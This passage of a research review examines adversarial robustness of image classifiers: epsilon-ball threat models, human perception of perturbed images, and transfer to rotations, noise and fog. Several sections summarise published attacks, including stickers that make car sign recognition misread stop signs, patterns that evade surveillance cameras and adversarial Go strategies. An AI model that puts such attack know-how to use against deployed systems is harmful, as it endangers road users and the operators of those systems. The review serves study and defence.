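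Changes designed for the ordinary network hardly affected people, even at an L2 size of 30. With changes of the same size designed for a robust network, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When these changes targeted a category chosen in advance, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal had no such effect at that size. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

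A change of size 30 is large for robustness research, at ten times the radius used to train the robust network. It would change each of an image's 150,528 values by about 20/255 if spread evenly, while RobustBench's ImageNet radius is 4/255. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people change their answers inside the usual balls. It does show that random noise is a poor way to find out, since people easily withstand random changes of size 30.

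To fool a robust network on CIFAR-10, an attack has to add something that resembles another class, and people respond to it too. As networks improve, a larger share of the remaining "failures" may therefore be images whose true label has changed or become unclear.

### False alarms from verifiers

Verifiers rely on the same assumption. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often it causes false alarms, which are counterexamples where the network's new label is reasonable for the altered image. They ran α,β-CROWN on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and checked the counterexamples it found. They allowed an image to have several acceptable labels, since an altered 0, for instance, might also look like a 6.

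The researchers used a group of other classifiers in place of a human expert and accepted a label if about 30% of the group chose it. By this standard, 6.9% of the counterexamples for one MNIST network and 1.95% of those for one CIFAR-10 network were false alarms. The researchers then checked the same counterexamples by hand and found many false alarms that the group had missed. The corrected counts are 79 of 695 for MNIST (11.4%, though the paper gives 12.86%) and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10 (5.7%).

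The radius was only 0.03 on both data sets, a tenth of the radius at which Tramèr and colleagues found changed labels on MNIST. A likely reason for the false alarms is that some unaltered digits are already ambiguous, and therefore close to a true border.

Afzal and colleagues then changed the property to allow any label that the group accepted for the original image. In a manual check, false alarms for the MNIST network fell to 3.22%, but the number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307. For most images with a false alarm, the verifier seems to have found another counterexample that also violated the new property. So the usual property more often leads to a misleading counterexample for a real failure than to failing a network that should have passed. One risk of the new property is that it permits any mistake the other classifiers share.

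### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) give the best defence of the usual radii in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance in each data set, with a few duplicates and very noisy images removed. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

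| Data set | Radius used in attacks | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Half the distance matters because of a theorem in the same paper. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly and keeps that label throughout a ball of radius r around the image. That classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An image that moves by less than r keeps its label because it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. All four radii in the table are well below half the distance.

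This result is compatible with people changing their labels inside the balls, because Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the data set, not the distance from an image to the point where a person would change its label. MNIST contains few shapes halfway between a 4 and a 9, but the ball around a 4 may contain many. The limit for MNIST is 0.369, yet people relabelled about a quarter of the handmade digits at 0.3. The limit for CIFAR-10 is about 27/255, yet changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people.

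At a radius of 0.3, the nearest-class classifier would therefore have perfect robust accuracy on MNIST but would still make invariance errors on the altered digits. A wide gap between classes means that the property is consistent with the labels in the data set, but the correct label can still change within a ball.

Some data sets lack such gaps. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found very similar inputs with different labels in five of the 13 data sets it examined. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that carefully selected benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

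### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Robust networks usually label fewer unaltered images correctly than standard networks do. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that this may be unavoidable and proves it for an artificial task.

In this task, each input is labelled + or − and has one feature that matches the label 95% of the time, plus many weak features. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, and each is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the label. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 identifies the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse all the shifts, which makes the average point to the wrong label.

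Some inputs have a reliable feature that points to + and weak features that point to −. Without an attacker, nearly all of these are − inputs whose reliable feature is wrong, which is the case for 5% of − inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them, so it must usually answer −. But the attacker can make 95% of + inputs look exactly like this, and the classifier will get at most a fifth of those right. The same applies with the signs reversed, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

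Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this task overlap, whereas those in real image data sets are far apart compared with the usual radius. They blame the training methods instead. On CIFAR-10, their network with adversarial training labelled 99.84% of training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images, while ordinary training reached 93.81% on the test images. The adversarially trained network had fitted its training images but did not generalise well enough to new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of their best method from 48.58% to 52.32% without reducing its ordinary accuracy.

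That improvement left most of the lost accuracy unexplained. The theorem proves that a suitable classifier exists, but building the one it describes requires knowing every possible member of each class in advance. Tsipras and colleagues argue that even if a perfect classifier exists, a network may reach high accuracy through fragile patterns that robust training stops it from using. They also found that adversarial training could raise accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many.

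Later results suggest that better training can recover part of the lost accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, reached 93.68% accuracy. That is ten points higher than Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and its robust accuracy was also much higher. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, left the most informative parts of each training image unaltered and attacked only the rest. This raised accuracy on unaltered images while keeping much of the robustness, which fits the idea that ordinary adversarial training teaches networks to ignore some meaningful details.

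Robustness need not reduce accuracy where the epsilon-balls don't reach into other classes. Where a ball crosses a true class boundary, a classifier can't be both robust and correct across the whole ball, but ordinary test accuracy may not reveal this. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore recommend judging a classifier on sensitivity errors and invariance errors as well as accuracy.

### How can anyone justify an epsilon?

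Many researchers use the customary radius. *SORA* (2026), which presents a faster form of adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most data sets because earlier work did. For greyscale medical images of tissue, it reduces the radius to 3/255 to avoid accidentally changing the true label. The precaution is sensible, but the researchers chose the radius by judgement.

One standard is that people shouldn't notice the change. Redgrave and Czajka asked people to spot altered images and found that they almost always missed the smallest changes, but noticed larger ones within the usual 8/255 limit fairly often. An invisible change is unlikely to change what a person would call the image, so this standard is safe for tasks that people do by eye. But it is stricter than necessary, because people can notice a faint pattern on a photograph of a horse and still recognize the horse.

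Half the distance between classes is an upper limit on the radius, since larger balls around inputs with different labels may overlap. A radius below this limit still needs checking with people, as the MNIST results show.

Researchers could check this directly by asking people to label images altered at several radii. The experiments above suggest that the changes should come from attacks on a robust network or from a person trying to alter the meaning, since random noise and attacks on ordinary networks greatly understate the problem. The same judges should also label the unaltered images, so that ordinary mistakes aren't blamed on the change. For X-rays or tissue samples, the judges need to be specialists. Even then, the check can only give a reason to lower the radius, because a change that alters the label may exist even if nobody finds one.

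The right radius differs between images, so any single value for a whole data set is a compromise. For ambiguous images, a list of acceptable labels like the one Afzal and colleagues used may work better than a smaller radius. Reporting results at several radii, as Redgrave and Czajka do at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, at least lets readers choose the largest one they find credible for the task.

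## Do real attackers stay inside the ball?

A well-chosen epsilon defines which small changes a classifier should ignore, but it doesn't limit attackers, who may find a large change easier to make. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues looked for real threats that the epsilon-ball describes. Goodfellow had helped to make the property popular through a 2014 paper with Shlens and Szegedy.

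Gilmer and his co-authors asked researchers to state a threat model, an account of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They inferred nearly the same threat model from well over fifty papers on defences. In that model, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by at most epsilon.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

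- Indistinguishable changes: the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that a person could not detect. Gilmer and his co-authors searched for a real product or service whose attackers face this limit, and found no compelling example.
- Content-preserving changes: the attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border.
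- Non-suspicious inputs: the attacker may submit anything that seems ordinary to people nearby. A person whom face-recognition cameras are meant to keep out of a building can wear any disguise that the guards take for a real face.
- Content-constrained inputs: the attacker may submit anything that does a particular job. A spam email has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
- Unconstrained inputs: the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold any object in front of it.

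The ball comes closest to describing the first kind of attack, in which the change is imperceptible, but it describes even that kind poorly. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hardly noticeable, yet it usually moves the image far outside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers often benefit from subtlety, because a less visible change may go unnoticed for longer or be easier to deny. But an attacker whose invisible change fails can still try a visible one or start from a different input.

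An attacker who can choose the input may not need to change it. In what Gilmer and his co-authors call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they reduce accuracy on unaltered images. For example, Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 8/255 misclassifies about 43% of such images in the test set, so an attacker who submits them at random would need between two and three attempts on average.

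They also tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at a radius of 0.3. An attack that could change only the background, leaving the digit and the pixels next to it untouched, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the network. A ball big enough to include these images would also include images of other digits.

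### The stop sign

Many papers justify their work with the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that people see nothing wrong but a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no machine learning expertise and defeats even a perfect classifier, in any light and from any angle. Computing a subtle alteration does take expertise, and the result may not work on the car's actual network.

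Cars also have to cope with missing or misleading signs when there is no attacker. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, pedestrians wear T-shirts printed with road signs, and classifiers misread some ordinary signs. Designers therefore need cars that stay safe when a sign is missing or the classifier is wrong, and such cars should also survive many attacks on the classifier.

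The comparison leaves out that a subtle attack may last longer. A fallen sign endangers every driver, so someone will probably report it, while a pattern that affects only automated cars could stay up for weeks. A car that uses a map to cope with missing signs might also be misled by a stop sign that it reads as a speed limit. But the attacker still only needs the altered sign to go unreported, and drivers are used to seeing graffiti on signs.

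### Attacks on real road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used that fact in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern computed to make a network classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The network gave that label in all 15 photographs taken from fixed positions, and in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. Without the stickers, it classified the sign correctly in every frame.

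These stickers are far outside the usual L-infinity ball, since a black sticker on red paint changes the pixels it covers by most of their range. The researchers had little choice but to make large changes, because a camera may not register very small ones. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones.

Eykholt and his co-authors gave themselves several advantages. They knew the network's weights because they had built it, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With less careful cropping, the network mislabeled the sign 90% of the time and read it as a speed limit about 70% of the time. A car must first use a program called a detector to find the sign in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected on this point, and Eykholt and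 colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack did fool detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how widely such attacks work. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the detector and tried them on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They didn't know how the cars' software worked, so they designed the attack patterns using two publicly available types of detector. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, with three drives for each.

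Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%. In the original papers, attacks designed on one network and tried on another succeeded 51.6% of the time on average. The 6.67% rate understates the danger to that one car, because an attacker who could buy or rent the same car model could find out which pattern works and use only that.

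The researchers attribute part of the low rate to memory. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for as little as one second and kept it there until they had driven past its position. Suppose a car checks for a sign ten times as it approaches, and a pattern hides the sign 90% of the time, independently at each check. The pattern has to succeed at all ten checks, which happens about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A pattern that makes the car detect a fake sign has to succeed only once, so it would work about 65% of the time even if it fooled the car at just 10% of checks. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full knowledge of the network.

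Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks it faced, while the car that failed twice had it. The tests also took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park and covered only hidden signs, not fake ones. The results still support the economic part of Gilmer and colleagues' argument, since a computed pattern failed on most of the cars and knocking the sign over would have hidden it from all of them.

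### What attackers are known to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the network was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers had known for decades.

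One reason is that attackers rarely get to study the network. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has four layers, and the first ones block many attacks before they reach the layer where deep learning matters most. Its response is also delayed, so spammers can't easily tell which change helped. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the first- and third-placed teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

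This evidence excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, because the 9,000 pages were all ones it had classified with low confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Attackers can also search for small changes without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try changes at random and keep the best.

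Later reviews reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real attacks, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. Some were carried out on real products by academics who meant no harm, and it was unclear who else would want to attack those products. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) covers programs that detect network intrusions, and repeats that there is no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients.

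The publicised cases of 2026 are demonstrations, and their changes are easy to see. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes an attempt to confuse Flock surveillance cameras, and Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reports that the cameras didn't recognise it as a car. DeFlockILM's *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the cameras, explains similar work by Benn Jordan. Paganini's *Project noRecognition* (2026) reports that researchers tested 31 million patterns against surveillance software, with promising results but a large gap between simulation and real use. In September, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reported that black and white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance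 from an obstacle.

Some people have a motive to evade cameras, so these demonstrations are closer to a real threat than the subtle stop sign. But a car covered in a computed pattern stands out to people more than an ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues had considered a similar case, a licence plate altered to fool traffic cameras, and argued that drivers would prefer simpler methods that also defeat a person reviewing the footage.

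### Losing to legal moves

An attacker can win at Go without altering any input. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but otherwise it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

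The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14% of the computing power used for KataGo. Amateurs could beat the adversary. It beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

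KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions with such rings, and the original adversary almost stopped winning. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against adversaries trained specifically to beat them. These are the results when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move, which makes it much harder to exploit:

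| Defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Each defence helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, for example, the program beat all the earlier adversaries, and one new adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. But defending against a known attack was much easier than defending against the next one, even when the next one was another way of capturing a ring.

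An epsilon-ball would be the wrong requirement for Go, because a single stone can decide a game and two nearly identical positions may deserve opposite evaluations. Tseng and colleagues instead wanted a program that doesn't make losing blunders a human would avoid, that takes a lot of compute to train an adversary against, and that can overcome its weaknesses by searching further. These results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit using only legal, unaltered inputs. They are only weak evidence about how often image classifiers fail.

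### Why small changes may still matter

Someone who can upload any image file can upload one that differs from an ordinary photograph by 8/255, so a network that fails inside the ball also fails against this attacker. Gilmer and his co-authors use the same reasoning to catch faulty experiments. If a defence seems to do better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one, the test is incomplete, because the more powerful attacker could have copied the weaker one. Robustness inside the ball is therefore necessary for security against anyone who can make every change in the ball, provided that the true label stays the same. It isn't sufficient, because the same attacker can also make changes outside the ball.

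This defence of the property depends on what the attacker controls. Someone uploading an image file can set every pixel, but someone putting stickers on an object can't control what a camera records to within 8/255. Malware authors can't use a change that stops their program from working. In the sticker and malware cases, a failure inside the ball is still a sign that the network is fragile, but it doesn't prove that a practical attack exists.

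A second argument for studying such a narrow problem is that it makes research claims easy to refute. Once the data set, norm and radius are fixed, one altered image can disprove a claim of robustness, and nobody can object that the attacker broke the rules. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported. A claim that a Go program avoids the blunders a human would avoid is harder to refute, because it takes a good player to judge which blunders those are.

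This makes the ball useful for testing, but doesn't show that robustness inside it is necessary or sufficient for security. In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended it as a toy problem whose solution might help with harder ones. If solving it did help, success inside the ball would be evidence of wider safety. But by 2018 the best solutions mostly trained models directly for the test and, according to Gilmer and colleagues, didn't seem to generalise.

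Some attackers have a reason to keep changes small. A pirate wants the stream to look as good as the original, and someone trying to get a banned picture past an image-matching filter wants people to recognise it. If invisible changes defeat the filter, the attacker can distribute a nearly perfect copy. A good filter must therefore be robust to small changes, and this argument is particularly strong because the uploader controls every pixel. That robustness would be enough only if larger changes made the copy worthless, but pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers accept the result. A certificate at 8/255 would force pirates to accept lower quality but wouldn't stop them.

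Whether that protection justifies the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how common such attackers are. In a separate passage of the 2018 paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about the test set attack, arguing that errors an attacker can easily find and repeat may deserve more weight than a simple count would give them. He recommends weighting ordinary and attacked inputs by how often each will occur. In his example, one robustly trained network was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

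In Bunzel's CIFAR-10 averages, defended networks lose 7.59 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and reach 53.44% accuracy under attack. If an undefended network scores close to zero under attack, the two kinds of network make equally many mistakes when attacked images make up 7.59 ÷ (7.59 + 53.44), or about 12%, of all inputs. This assumes that mistakes on attacked and ordinary images are equally harmful and that every attacker stays inside the ball. Images with larger changes that defeat both networks don't count towards the 12%, and the defended network still makes more mistakes on unattacked images.

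## Does robustness inside the ball carry over to other changes in the input?

Robust training could be worthwhile even if real attackers don't stay inside the ball, provided that it also protects a network against changes it wasn't trained on. These changes can come from other attacks or from causes that involve no attacker, such as fog or a tilted camera. Researchers call a difference between training inputs and later inputs a distribution shift. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) separates shifts that introduce new objects from subtler ones, in which familiar objects appear against new backgrounds or as sketches. The studies below concern familiar objects, so the correct label is always one the classifier can choose.

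People often confuse three claims about transfer:

- Robust networks are more accurate under a shift. Nobody attacks the images, and the measure is ordinary accuracy on, for example, foggy photographs.
- Robust accuracy survives a shift. An attacker alters the foggy photographs by up to 8/255, and the measure is how many the network still labels correctly.
- Rankings survive a shift. The network with the highest robust accuracy on the benchmark is also the best one in fog, or against a new attack.

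Any of these can hold without the others. A network could lose half its robust accuracy in fog and still beat every rival there.

### Other norms and larger radii

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 networks, most of them trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to resist attacks inside a ball. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, they also tried an L-infinity attack with radius 12/255 and an L2 attack with radius 0.5. One small network with standard adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 49.4% under the original 8/255 attack and averaged 45.5% under the other two. Across all the networks, robust accuracy under the original attack accounted for more than 70% of the variation in robust accuracy at other radii and under the other norm.

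This transfer is unsurprising because the balls overlap. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by about 2/255, well within the L-infinity limit of 8/255. Training at that limit therefore covers many of the L2 changes too.

The overlap is smaller in the other direction, since moving every value by 8/255 takes an image far outside the L2 ball of radius 0.5. Li and colleagues tested the L2 networks on six new attacks, including changes of this kind, and robust accuracy fell by 42 percentage points on average. The L-infinity networks lost 18 points on a different set of six attacks.

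### Attacks of a different kind

Four of the six attacks in that study don't use an ordinary norm to limit the change. They recolour the image, warp it, or limit the change by an estimate of how different it looks to people. The same small network averaged only 19.1% against these four.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, studied the effect of increasing the training radius. They trained 48 networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes, each against one type of attack, and tested them on other types. The new attacks included warping, artificial fog and snow, and changes to the compressed form of a JPEG file. An optimiser chose the details of each attack, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, to do the most damage.

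To compare attacks of different strengths, they calculated

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies achieved by training against that attack).

A score of 100 means the network resists an attack as well as a network trained specifically against that attack. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks: L1, which limits the sum of all the changes, and five that don't use an ordinary norm. The L2 radius is in brightness levels, and equals about 9.4 when colours run from 0 to 1.

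| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training at 4/255 tripled the average score, so robustness inside the ball helps against quite different attacks. But increasing the radius to 16/255 raised the L-infinity score and lowered the average. Testing only with L-infinity attacks would have made the larger radius look like an improvement. Kang and colleagues suggest that at large radii a network fits the L-infinity attack too closely. The loss of ordinary accuracy can't fully explain the lower average, because an L2 network with an ordinary accuracy of only 68.3% still averaged 50.5.

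Whether robustness carries over also depends on the strength of the new attack. An L2-trained network seemed to resist gentle warping but lost that resistance when the warping was stronger.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), a later and much-revised version of the same paper, used eight attacks on the full ImageNet and reported plain accuracy. The average accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common image network, across the attacks was 1.6% with ordinary training, 10.0% with L-infinity training at a radius of 8/255 and 13.9% with L2 training at a radius of 5. The gains are large in relative terms, but both robust networks still misclassified more than 85% of attacked images. Their accuracy on unattacked images was also lower, at 54.5% with L-infinity training and 56.1% with L2 training, compared with 76.1% with ordinary training.

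The best network in that comparison, DINOv2, had no adversarial training. This large network, trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, averaged 27.7% and classified 86.1% of unaltered images correctly. ConvNeXt-V2, another large network, averaged 19.2% even though L-infinity attacks at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. A network can therefore resist other attacks to some extent without being robust inside the ball.

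The table compares ConvNeXt-V2, attack by attack, with a smaller, older ConvNeXt that had L-infinity robust training at 4/255. The comparison suggests what robust training does and doesn't teach a model.

| Attack | Older network, robust training | ConvNeXt-V2, no robust training |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG changes | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Snow | 30.2% | 4.0% |
| Warping | 23.8% | 39.1% |
| Coloured polygons laid over the image | 2.5% | 16.1% |

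The robust network did better than the other network against snowflakes and against faint changes spread over the whole image, which resemble the attack used in its training. It did worse when the attack bent the image or covered it with shapes. The two networks also differ in size, design and training data, so robust training may not account for all of the differences in performance.

Combining adversarial training with data augmentation can improve robustness to unforeseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, which varies the training images, to adversarial training at 8/255. Accuracy against unforeseen attacks rose from 41.4% to 47.4%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.1%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% against the attacks.

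### Rotations and shifts

Slightly rotated or shifted images usually lie far outside the ball, so a network can be robust throughout the ball without being trained on any such images.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and counted the image as a failure if any combination produced a wrong label.

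| Data set and training | Unaltered | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10, rotations and shifts | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |

L-infinity training gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it made the MNIST network much more vulnerable to them. The damage on MNIST came mainly from shifts, which alone reduced the robust network's accuracy to 34.13%, compared with 89.80% for the ordinary one. Rotations alone left both at about 71% or 72%. Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts as "largely orthogonal". When they combined the two kinds of change, the drops in accuracy roughly added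 up.

The last row of the table gives the result of training directly on rotated and shifted images. For each training image, Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random rotations and shifts and trained on the one with the highest loss. When they also classified each test image by a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly rotated and shifted copies, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 82%.

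Li and colleagues also found that, among CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy in the L-infinity ball had almost no correlation with resistance to the warping attack. A network trained only against warping had an L-infinity robust accuracy of 0.1%.

Gradient-based search, a usual way to test robustness, can miss this weakness. When Engstrom and colleagues used gradients to search for the worst rotation and shift, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still scored 62.69%, though the grid search showed that its worst-case accuracy was no higher than 2.80%. Trying ten random rotations and shifts lowered its accuracy to 20.13%. The loss rises and falls many times as an image turns, so a search that follows the gradient stops at the nearest peak.

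### Noise

Random noise has the closest mathematical connection to the ball. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the reasoning behind randomized smoothing to errors. If a classifier with a flat boundary mislabels a share μ of an image's noisy copies, and σ is again the standard deviation of the noise, the L2 distance from the image to the nearest error is

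d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

If σ is 0.1 and the error rate in noise, μ, is 1%, the distance to the nearest error is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is √3072 × 0.1, or about 5.54, from the original, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

Ford and colleagues found that several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came close to this prediction, even though neural networks don't have flat boundaries. In one example, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicted that the nearest poodle error was 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the error rate for one label doesn't give the distance to the nearest error overall.

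The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a stricter result that holds for an error boundary of any shape, not just a flat one. The median distance from a noisy copy (rather than from the original image) to the nearest error can't exceed −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ). A network that is robust around noisy images must therefore make very few errors in noise. With σ at 0.1, for example, it can keep most noisy copies at least 0.5 from an error only if it mislabels fewer than about one in 3.5 million.

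The theorem doesn't cover a network that is robust only around clean images, such as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training had made this network more resistant to small changes but no more accurate on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved both.

Because of this connection, measuring accuracy in noise is also a quick way to check new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that had seemed to work only because they made gradients useless to an attacker. None of them improved accuracy in noise, so this test would have exposed the problem without a better attack.

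### Blur, fog and low contrast

A standard benchmark applies 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, weather effects and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues used it to compare an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and a network trained on noisy images. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both improved average performance across the corruptions, but adversarial training helped more with blur and less with noise.

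Both methods reduced accuracy in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. This 30-point drop can't be seen in an average over all 15 corruptions, but it could matter a great deal for a self-driving car at dusk.

A likely explanation is that robust training teaches a network to ignore faint differences, since an attacker could have put them there. Noise adds faint differences and blur removes them, so a network that relies on them less handles both better. Low contrast, however, makes important differences faint too. If an animal is 60 brightness levels lighter than its background, cutting the contrast to a quarter shrinks the gap to 15 levels. An attacker with a radius of 8/255 could close a gap of up to 16 levels by darkening the animal and lightening the background, so training encourages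 the network to ignore an outline that faint. Fog reduces contrast in a similar way.

Even a gain in accuracy on noisy images can depend on seemingly minor details. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy ImageNet images raised accuracy in noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when they added the noise directly. Accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

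### Allowing for ordinary accuracy

Robust networks usually start with lower accuracy on unmodified inputs, which can make comparisons misleading in either direction. When Engstrom and colleagues randomly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell by 32 points for their ordinary network and only 22 for their robust one. The ordinary network still labelled more of the moved images correctly, because it had started 12 points higher. It is therefore the better choice for an operator who cares about the number of mistakes.

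Researchers who want to know whether a training method gives special protection ask a different question. They compare each network with others of similar ordinary accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy expected from the network's score on the original test set.

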